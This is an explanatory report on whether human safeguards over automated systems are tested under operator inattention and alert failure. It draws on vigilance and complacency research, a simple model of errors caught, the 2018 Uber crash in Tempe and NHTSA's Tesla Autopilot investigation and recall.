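# Whether human oversight safeguards for automated systems are tested under inattention and alert failure

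## What a human safeguard is and how it can fail

A human safeguard is a person whose job is to notice an automated system's errors and correct them in time. Examples include the driver of a car that steers itself, the pilots of an airliner on autopilot, the screener at an airport X-ray machine, and the developer who approves or refuses the actions of a coding agent (an AI program that writes and runs software for its user). A person in this position is generally called an operator.

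Few designers rely on the operator's attention alone. They add alerts, which are sounds, lights or vibrations meant to draw attention to a hazard, a fault or the operator's own inattention. Many newer cars, for example, have a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to judge whether the driver is attentive and issues an alert if not. Alert failures include alerts that do not go off, come too late, or sound where the operator cannot hear them.

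Much of the literature calls the whole arrangement human oversight. In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, a review of twelve articles on safety-critical industries, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) define it as supervising, monitoring and intervening. They add that the overseer must know enough to understand what the system is doing and have enough power to change it.

### From error to correction

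Suppose a car is steering itself along a motorway when its software loses the lane markings on a bend and the car carries straight on. The driver has to learn of the error, either by watching the road or because an alert sounds. Then she has to understand it, which is harder if she has just looked up from a phone than if she saw the bend coming. Finally, she has to act, and her action has to take effect before the car leaves the road.

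The safeguard fails if any link in this chain breaks. A chime that sounds on time secures only one link, because the person may still not be ready to act. Saghafian and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 27 seconds for people to recover from a secondary task before they take over a vehicle.

The importance of each link depends on how the person and the machine divide the work. For cars, the engineering body SAE International defines six levels of automation. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency braking. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system, also known as partial automation, does both, but the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. At Level 3 the system drives by itself under set conditions and the driver may look away, but must take over when the system requests it. Level 4 needs no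 human fallback within its set conditions, and Level 5 has no such limits. The main defence at Level 2 is therefore the operator's own watching, backed up by the alert, while Level 3 relies almost entirely on the alert.

### Why reliable machines are hard to watch

Research on sustained watching began with radar. During the Second World War, British aircrews hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more radar blips the longer a patrol lasted, although they were well trained and had every reason to pay attention. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter written with tank crews in mind, recounts how the Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem and how the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated it in the laboratory.

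Mackworth's clock test was very dull. Shalev (2022), *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes how participants watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface, the same distance every second. Twelve times in twenty minutes the pointer skipped a step, and they had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them. Detection dropped after the first thirty minutes and stayed low for the remainder of the session, but the half-hour rest fully restored it.

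Shalev calls the drop drastic, but *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts it at only about 10 percent after half an hour, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. Mackworth found that performance rose sharply when a telephone message after an hour encouraged participants to try harder. In another condition, warning them beforehand to be on high alert whenever a second display showed an aircraft in a danger zone made no difference. This is modest evidence in favour of alerts, because the message interrupted participants during the task, while the warning was a standing instruction.

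The evidence for this decline has held up well. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a Dalhousie University review of some 75 years of experiments, reproduces curves from three laboratories. People in those experiments caught roughly 67 to 85 percent of signals at the start of watches lasting up to two hours, and between just over 50 and about 75 percent by the end. The signals came about thirty times an hour, far more often than a finished product should make a dangerous mistake.

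*Vigilance and Target Detection* describes exceptions. In experiments with 6 to 36 signal sources, the decline was small or absent over several hours, though participants still missed signals throughout.

Researchers still disagree about why detections fall. Since the 1960s they have analysed detection with two quantities. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the observer's average impression of a signal and of a non-signal, divided by the standard deviation of those impressions. The criterion is how strong an impression must be before the observer reports a signal. Detections fall if d′ shrinks or the criterion becomes stricter, but a stricter criterion also reduces false alarms. Broadbent and Gregory found only a stricter criterion in their experiments of 1963 and 1965, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a shrinking d′ in 1963.

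*The vigilance decrement* adds a third possible cause, that people stop attending for stretches of the watch. They report nothing during those stretches, which looks in the statistics like a mixture of the other two causes. The cause matters in practice because an alert ought to help a person who has looked away, but should do less for one who is looking at the display and can no longer tell a fault from noise.

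Mackworth's participants had no automated help. People who supervise automation that is usually right face a further difficulty, which psychologists call complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives the usual definition, in which an operator monitoring an automated system checks it less often than the task requires and performs worse as a result.

The classic demonstration is *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which reports two experiments with 40 people on a desktop flight simulation. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the same design in detail for 24 adults. Each participant manually kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks, while a computer monitored four gauges for malfunctions, which occurred sixteen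 times every ten minutes. When it detected one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to spot the drifting pointer and press a key.

The experimenters varied how reliable the automation was. For some participants it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block, for others it caught 9 of 16, and for the rest it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. The experimenters told all participants beforehand that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed. Participants with alternating reliability were soon catching more than 80 percent of the malfunctions the automation missed. Those with constant reliability caught far fewer, and according to the 1993 abstract, the gap appeared after about twenty minutes. When the experimenters switched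 the automation off for the last twenty minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the alternating group.

Trusting a good machine too much does not fully explain why people miss its failures. Parasuraman and colleagues report that when monitoring the gauges was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently however reliable the computer was, so competition for attention was part of the cause. In the 1992 report's group whose computer had constant reliability, people whose computer caught 56 percent of faults did no better than those whose computer caught 87.5 percent. Constant reliability seemed to lull people more than high reliability did.

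Later work suggests that the quality of the automation matters too. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites several studies in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems. Complacency also appears in experts, and according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, simple practice does not remove it.

The evidence is not entirely consistent. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, an experiment with sixteen volunteers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, set out to show that people's minds wander more when automation is more reliable, but found that mind wandering did not depend on reliability. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the earlier literature on partial automation in cars as mixed. The original experiments also used automation that missed at least one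 fault in eight, which is much worse than anything a manufacturer would sell. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected in 1992 that complacency would matter even at 99 percent reliability or above, but they did not test this. It seems safe to say that a busy operator with steady automation often misses its failures, but only testing a given product can show how often this happens.

### Bainbridge's ironies

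The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a similar worry in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a decade before the complacency experiments, based on argument rather than experiment. Writing mainly about industrial plants run from a control room, she observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, including the emergencies nobody knows how to automate. But automation also makes the operator less able to handle those emergencies, because manual skill fades without use. A once-expert operator who takes over may make the process swing around its target, and then be unable to tell whether the odd readings come from the fault or from his own clumsy corrections.

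An operator who has just been summoned by an alarm also doesn't know how the plant has been running. Operators who ran a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but he has had no time to do that.

Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge argued that nobody can keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Mackworth's numbers do not support a claim that strong, since people in such experiments continue to catch half the signals or more. But a safeguard that misses a third of errors is a poor one, and her next point does not depend on the exact figure. If people cannot watch for rare faults, an automatic alarm must do it, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. The operator is poorly suited to this because a broken alarm is another rare fault to watch for. Requiring a written log does not help much,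 because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

She thought some rare events might need "alarms on alarms", but warned that too many flashing lights confuse people. She wanted automation to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can recover. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. Where a failure leaves people only seconds to respond, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

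### How much of the error gets caught

A short formula puts the operator's attention and the alert together:

share of errors caught = a·s + (1 − a)·d·r

Here a is the chance that the operator is attentive when the system errs, and s is the chance that an attentive operator understands the error and acts in time. The chance that the alert fires in time is d, and r is the chance that an inattentive operator recovers after it. The first term of the sum covers errors that occur while the operator is attentive, and the second covers those that an inattentive operator could catch only after an alert.

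In an invented example, s is 0.95, d is 0.9 and r is 0.8. If operators are attentive 90 percent of the time, the share caught is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8, which is 0.927. If they are attentive half the time, it falls only to 0.835, because the alert makes up for most of the missing attention. If the alert is also silent, so that d is zero, the share drops to 0.475. At Level 3, where the driver may look away, a could be close to zero. The share caught would then be about d·r, which is 0.72 when the alert works as in the first case.

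If a developer tests this safeguard only with attentive operators, a equals 1, the second half of the sum vanishes, and the result is s, which is 0.95. The result would be the same with an excellent alert, a useless one or none. Ordinary trials tend towards this situation unintentionally, because participants know they are being observed, expect something to happen, and may finish before the half-hour at which Mackworth's participants began to flag. Improving the performance of attentive operators would also help little. When operators are attentive half the time, raising s to 1 lifts the share from 0.835 to 0.86, while losing the alert lowers it by 0.36.

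The formula is a simplification that treats attention as either on or off. It assumes that an inattentive operator cannot catch a fault without an alert, although a jolt or a strange noise will sometimes get the operator's attention. It also assumes that an attentive operator does not need the alert, which may be untrue for faults that are hard to see.

A more dangerous mistake is to measure a and d separately and then treat them as unrelated. The relevant figure is the chance that the alert fires when the operator is inattentive and the system has erred, and one cause can produce both inattention and alert failure. Some cars judge attention by the slight force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* points out that drivers can defeat such a sensor by placing an object on the wheel. The car then registers the driver as attentive,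 so it does not issue the alert meant for an inattentive driver.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of inattentive drivers fool the sensor in this way. The effective d falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the share caught at half attention falls from 0.835 to 0.655. A tester whose drivers only let go of the wheel would still measure d as 0.9.

The gauge experiment is a useful example because it has the same flaw built in. Its red warning light and its automatic repair depended on a single detection routine. In the more reliable condition, the red light came on for 14 of 16 malfunctions, so d averaged 0.875 across all of them. For the two malfunctions that needed a human, d was zero, because the red light never came on and the green light kept signalling that all was well.

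### Four conditions for a test

An operator may be attentive or inattentive, and an alert may work or fail, which gives four test conditions. They are shown here with the formula's predictions for the invented values above.

| Operator | Alert | What the test measures | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | Working | s, with the alert as a possible help | 0.95 |
| Attentive | Failed | s, without that help | 0.95 |
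| Inattentive | Working | r, recovery after the alert | 0.80 |
| Inattentive | Failed | whatever defence is left | 0 |

The two rows for attentive operators are identical only because the formula assumes that they do not need the alert. Testing both conditions would check that assumption. Testing the last row is useful even when everyone expects a bad result, because it shows whether anything else, such as automatic braking, keeps the error from causing harm.

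Testers can create all four conditions with ordinary methods. They can produce inattention with a competing task or a long, uneventful session, as psychologists have done since the 1940s, and they can silence an alert by switching it off, using a simulator or a closed track if the risk requires it. For any human safeguard, we can therefore ask which of these conditions its developers tested before release, which anyone tested only afterwards, and which the public record leaves unknown. A gap in the public record doesn't show that a condition went untested, because a company may have run a test and never published it.

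## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a prototype self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat behind the wheel. Uber paid her to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake.

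The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The evidence was unusually good because the car had logged what its sensors detected and a cabin camera had filmed Vasquez.

Uber intended the system to drive without human help on routes it had mapped in advance, which would make it Level 4. During testing, Vasquez had to watch the road the whole time, like the driver of a Level 2 car.

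### The last six seconds

The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was traveling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead. This timeline combines the car's log with the cabin video.

| Seconds before impact | System's classification of Herzberg and predicted path | Other events |
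|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, stationary, partly in the car's lane | System plans to steer around her |
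| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | One-second delay begins |
| About 1 | Unchanged | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Unchanged | Alert sounds |
| 0.02 | Unchanged | Vasquez begins to steer |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its past movement, but it discarded that history whenever the object's classification changed. After each change, it treated Herzberg as a new object and predicted that she would either stay still or move with the traffic. Uber had also not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it consistently tracked someone as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

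The one-second delay was deliberate. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or for a more abrupt change in braking than it allowed. When the software detected one, it delayed braking for a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried false alarms could make the car manoeuvre violently.

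No alert sounded when the one-second delay began. If the danger remained when the delay ended, the software braked as hard as Uber allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began slowing the car gently, rather than braking hard to soften the impact. The car had slowed slightly for a planned turn and hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The late alert was therefore not a malfunction. In this kind of emergency, the software alerted the operator only after calculating that its permitted braking could not prevent the crash. The alert also depended on the same classification and path prediction that had failed, much as the warning light in Parasuraman and colleagues' gauge experiment depended on the routine that missed the faults.

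The delay may have removed the last chance to stop. When it began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and had roughly 73 feet left, based on the speeds in its log. Stopping in that distance would have required an average deceleration of about 0.85 g (the speed squared, divided by twice the distance). That is more than Uber's limit of 0.71 g, but less than the 0.92 g that police found the car could achieve on that road. The margin is too small to conclude that immediate full braking would have saved Herzberg, but it would certainly have made the impact much slower.

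### Where the operator was looking

The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash. For 34 percent of that time, or nearly eleven minutes, Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone before setting off. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same stretch of road where it happened. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

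If we count looking down as inattention, the chance that she was attentive at any given moment (a in the earlier formula) was at most 0.66 on this trip. It may have been lower, because she could have faced the road without paying attention to it.

Records from a streaming service showed a television show playing on Vasquez's account throughout the trip. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed that she had not touched it. Her lawyers later gave a different account of why she was not watching the road, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). They said she had been looking at a work messaging app on the company phone, which was on her knee, while the show played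 on her own phone on the passenger seat.

The NTSB thought an attentive operator could have prevented the crash. It assumed that even an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg until the car came out of the bend, 3.9 seconds before impact, because drivers in a curve tend not to look beyond their own lane. It estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to see her and start responding.

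This estimate is cautious in one respect, because it assumes the car would travel at full speed for the 2.1 seconds it needed to stop, when a braking car covers much less distance. But it also assumes that someone supervising a machine reacts like someone driving. A critic on the website Visual Expert faults the police investigation for ignoring evidence that supervisors of self-driving cars perform much worse than ordinary drivers. The police visibility test also overstated the operator's chances of seeing a pedestrian. An officer saw a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but he was driving at 5 mph and looking for her.

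The log also shows that Vasquez responded to an alert about 19 minutes before the crash. The system signalled that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. This suggests that she could respond to an alert if it came early enough, but one response is weak evidence, particularly as the NTSB does not state where she was looking at the time.

### The missing defences

The Volvo came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which brakes without the driver's help when a crash is imminent. Both could detect pedestrians, and both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way of choosing between conflicting commands.

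Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems switched on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, while Vasquez was still looking down, and the car would have started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

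Volvo had a stake in this result, and its simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. The radar problem was also solvable. By the time Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking should take priority.

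In autumn 2017 Uber removed another safeguard, the second person in each car. Until then, one person had watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber gave the driver a simpler tablet and the recording task, which allowed it to run more cars. The second person had not been there mainly to look for hazards, but might have seen Herzberg and would have made it harder for the driver to watch television unnoticed.

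At the time of the crash, Uber also did not monitor its operators in real time. The cabin camera recorded Vasquez, but the car had no system to detect whether she was watching the road, and no alert sounded when she looked away.

### What Uber checked and what it assumed

Uber's plan assumed that an attentive operator would recognise a hazard and take over in time. To keep operators ready, Uber told them to hold their hands just above the steering wheel and one foot over the brake, and it banned phones. It trained them for at least three weeks. On a closed course, trainees faced motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Some of these imitated jaywalkers, which Uber had not designed its software to expect.

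Managers could check attention afterwards by reviewing the cabin video, but they told the NTSB that they did this infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers reviewing the video still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving.

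The 18 cases are the most important evidence about Uber's assumption because they show that, before the crash, Uber had direct evidence of operators using phones at the wheel, and it still removed the second person and relied on the remaining one. The cases cannot be used to calculate a violation rate, because Uber recorded only the violations it found. The NTSB concluded that the company had not adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency. At the time, Uber's testing division had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

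### The operator or the company

The board members voted 3–0 on the probable cause, according to Insurance Journal (2019). They found that Vasquez had failed to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. They also found that Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which they traced to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing.

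Arizona prosecutors said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an undesignated felony, so a court could reclassify it as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

At the hearing, NHPR reported, the prosecutor argued that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber shared the blame and had made a crash inevitable sooner or later by sending her out without a second employee. Streetsblog's *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reports that when prosecutors brought the charge, street-safety advocates feared a case against her alone would let off her employer, the carmaker and the road's designers.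 The journalist Lauren Smiley wrote a magazine feature from the operator's side, which Longreads' *I'm the Operator* (2022) describes as showing how powerful interests shaped Vasquez's fate.

The case against Vasquez is serious. She repeatedly broke a rule she knew, on a public road at night. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, asks whether anyone could reasonably have been expected to respond instantly. But if the NTSB's estimate of two to four seconds is right, she did not need to. It is also doubtful how far complacency excuses her. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of complacency, but participants in the classic experiments missed faults while doing other tasks the experimenters had assigned, whereas Vasquez chose her distraction.

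The prosecutor's phrase "one job" was not quite accurate, because since the change in 2017 a lone operator had also been required to record events on the tablet, which meant looking away from the road. Visual Expert objects that the NTSB accepted that people are poor monitors of automation and then named the operator's poor monitoring as the probable cause. The objection has some merit, although the NTSB does not assign legal fault and its contributing factors deal mostly with Uber. In a separate statement, Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg described complacency at Uber too, which dropped the second person because testing was going so well.

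For anyone designing a safeguard, Vasquez's guilt matters less than how common her behaviour was. Uber's cars had to be safe with the operators it employed, and it had already caught 18 of them with phones. Punishing one operator might deter others, but it would not make the alert sound earlier or re-enable the Volvo's automatic braking.

### Monitoring after the crash

Uber suspended road testing the day after the crash and resumed it nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and removed the one-second delay. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and required a break after two.

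The NTSB welcomed these changes but wrote only that they "begin to address" the problem. It described no test of how reliably the chime sounded, how quickly operators looked up, or what happened if the chime failed to sound. By late 2019, every company testing self-driving cars in Pennsylvania had two operators in each car, while Arizona still allowed companies to test as Uber had. These practices are too old to show how companies monitor their safety operators in 2025 and 2026, or whether any publish tests of that monitoring.

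Uber's closest approach to testing its human safeguard before the crash was closed-course training, in which trainees were attentive because they knew they were there to deal with hazards. The NTSB does not record whether the automated system was driving or whether any alert sounded, so it is unclear whether Uber tested attentive operators with a working alert or a failed one. There is no record that Uber tested an inattentive operator before the crash, with either kind of alert. The crash itself was the first known trial of inattention combined with a useless alert. Volvo later simulated what automatic braking could have done in that condition. The NTSB reports no test result, before or after the crash, for an inattentive operator with a timely alert.

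## Tesla Autopilot and the 2023 recall

Whenever customers switch on Autopilot, Tesla asks them to supervise it without pay or a training course. Uber paid and trained the people who did similar work on its prototypes.

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Together they make a Level 2 system. Tesla also sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can obey traffic signals and change lanes but still requires the driver to watch the road.

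### Measuring attention at the steering wheel

Earlier versions of Autopilot used a torque sensor to check whether the driver was paying attention. The sensor measured how hard the driver was turning the steering wheel. The software treated a small force as a sign that a hand was on the wheel, and therefore that the driver was paying attention.

A hand resting lightly on the wheel may produce too little force for the steering-wheel sensor to register. A driver reading a phone can produce enough with the other hand, and so can an object fixed to the rim. The sensor can't detect where the driver is looking or whether she understands what is happening ahead.

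The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, summarized two of its studies in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). The summary describes how Autopilot's alerts worked on a 2020 Model 3. If the sensor detected no hands for a short time, a grey icon of hands on a wheel appeared on the central display, with a flashing blue light and a message telling the driver to turn the wheel slightly. The driver could dismiss this reminder with a small steering movement, a tap on the turn-signal stalk or a flick of a dial on the steering wheel. If she did none of these soon enough, a series of increasingly insistent visual and audible warnings began. As a last resort, Autopilot slowed the car to a stop, switched itself off and stayed unavailable for the rest of the trip.

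### Fourteen new users

Researchers from IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent a 2020 Model 3 for a month each to 14 people who had never used Autopilot or any other partial automation. The car monitored drivers' attention only through the torque sensor.

The volunteers drove a little over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. In about half the cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough. Drivers responded within about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel.

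Only 72 warnings, about 2 percent, escalated beyond the first reminder. Sixteen of these went through the whole sequence and locked the driver out. One of the 14 volunteers had 12 of the lockouts, three others had the remaining four, and ten were never locked out.

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 percent, while the rate of escalations fell by 64 percent. Reminders also became about half a second shorter after the first week. Cameras in the car recorded the drivers during each alert and in the ten seconds before and after it. As the weeks passed, drivers spent more of that time looking away from the road, doing something else, or driving with both hands off the wheel. They also let go of the wheel sooner after an alert stopped.

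The camera footage suggested that drivers were becoming less attentive, at least around the alerts, but a company that looked only at how often warnings escalated would have concluded the opposite. IIHS did not report how attention changed during the rest of the driving, and 14 people are too few to show how common each pattern is among Tesla owners. Individuals also differ a lot, as the one driver with 12 lockouts shows.

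A companion study of 29 people driving a 2017 Volvo S90 found a similar problem with another maker's system, which also required hands on the wheel. The drivers ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. In the first two groups, distraction with the system on increased during the second half of the month. It did not increase in the third group, whose cars had improved attention reminders, but those drivers were distracted more than 30 percent of the time throughout. The researchers could not tell whether the updates caused the difference, partly because they had also begun recruiting people who drove more on highways.

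### When drivers learn to satisfy the alert

The Model 3's reminders mostly worked as Tesla designed them to. They appeared when the sensor detected no force, and drivers responded within seconds, which is a success by the usual measures of an alert. IIHS quoted the study's lead author, Alexandra Mueller, as saying that escalating reminders are very effective at changing drivers' behavior, but that better safeguards are needed to turn that change into attentive driving.

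The reminder requires drivers to move the wheel, so they learn to do that. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that people who learn that paying attention means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do just that. Drivers who already had a hand on the wheel also got frequent reminders, which probably strengthened the lesson, since watching the road more closely would not have prevented them.

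Such a reminder is also a poor warning of danger. It depends on the driver's hands, not on anything in the road, so it precedes a hazard only by coincidence, which keeps d in the earlier formula low. If a hazard is visible for ten seconds before impact and reminders arrive every three minutes, as they did on average in the study, the chance that one begins during those ten seconds is about 6 percent. It would be higher for a driver who often lets go of the wheel, but lower for one who has learned to nudge it before the reminder appears.

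A reminder is therefore useful only if it raises a, the chance that the driver is already attentive when something goes wrong. To find out whether it does, a tester has to record where drivers look between reminders, not just count their responses to prompts. A trial on the first day would miss the learning that took place over the month.

### NHTSA's crash investigation

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began a preliminary inquiry in August 2021 into eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autosteer and emergency vehicles stopped in the road. In June 2022 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (EA22-002). Among other things, NHTSA wanted to know whether Autopilot made drivers worse at supervising it.

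NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. Investigators examined 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022 in detail, using onboard video, event recorders and data logs. For another 510, up to the end of August 2023, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some. They set aside 489 of the 956, mostly because there was too little information, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot had not been fully engaged. The remaining 467 fell into three groups.

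| Type of crash | Crashes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 211 | The car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path |
| Low traction | 145 | The car lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left its lane |
| Inadvertent override | 111 | The driver unknowingly cancelled Autosteer while cruise control stayed on |

The frontal crashes bear most directly on attention. Thirteen of them were fatal, and 14 people died. In its detailed analysis, NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 frontal crashes. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 where it was visible for at least ten seconds. It was visible for less than two seconds in only eight.

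Most drivers did little in the time they had to react. Among 135 incidents with enough data, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78 percent steered that late or not at all. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA concluded from the available information that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

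Tesla's monitoring had in effect counted these inattentive drivers as attentive. NHTSA wrote that they crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria" and that Autopilot's warnings had not adequately kept their attention on the road.

A reminder when the hazard came into view might not have saved all of these drivers. Five seconds is ample for a driver who is watching the road, but it is far less than the time Saghafian and colleagues give for recovering from a secondary task. The monitoring needed to detect the drivers' inattention earlier.

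The override crashes reveal another weakness in using the steering wheel to measure attention. Autopilot required a slight turning force to show that the driver was there, but a stronger one cancelled Autosteer. Cruise control then kept the car moving while nobody steered. In the detailed analysis, 43 of the 55 override crashes happened less than five seconds after the override. NHTSA did not report how many of these drivers had been responding to a reminder, so it is unclear whether the reminders caused any of the crashes. It found that other makers' systems paused lane-centring while the driver steered and then resumed it. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then cancelled Autosteer, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

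The investigation started from crashes, so it cannot show how often drivers were inattentive on trips that ended safely. In the low-traction group, cars usually left the lane almost immediately, and better monitoring might have prevented few of those crashes. NHTSA also could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because the automatic reports Tesla received were mostly limited to crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. Airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes in the US.

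The evidence is much stronger on the narrower question of whether the monitoring kept drivers attentive. NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), described a "weak driver engagement system" unsuited to a system that let drivers do so little. NHTSA found this combination unusual among the Level 2 systems it compared. It also criticised the name Autopilot, because other makers used words such as "assist" that imply a shared task.

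### What the recall changed

Tesla agreed to a recall in December 2023, after almost two months of meetings with NHTSA. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) covers 2,031,220 cars, all of which Tesla estimated had the defect. It describes the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" of Autosteer. Tesla stated that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation.

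Tesla held that the driver operates the car and must keep their attention on the road and their hands on the wheel. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, the company told owners that their cars were safe to drive, although misusing Autosteer could increase the risk of a collision.

This view has some merit, since attentive drivers could have avoided many of the crashes or made them less severe, and Tesla had told drivers to pay attention. But "misuse" is an awkward word for what drivers did when they had passed the car's own test of attention. NHTSA called the misuse foreseeable and held that a Level 2 system should have controls suited to its design and to what drivers expect of it.

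Tesla's remedy was an over-the-air software update. Autosteer remained available, including on roads other than the highways Tesla intended it for. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists five changes.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers do not realise that Autosteer is off | An optional setting starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk. An accidental override then cancels cruise control too, so the car slows noticeably |
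| Drivers use Autopilot off highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | More monitoring just after it starts |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, placed higher on the central screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

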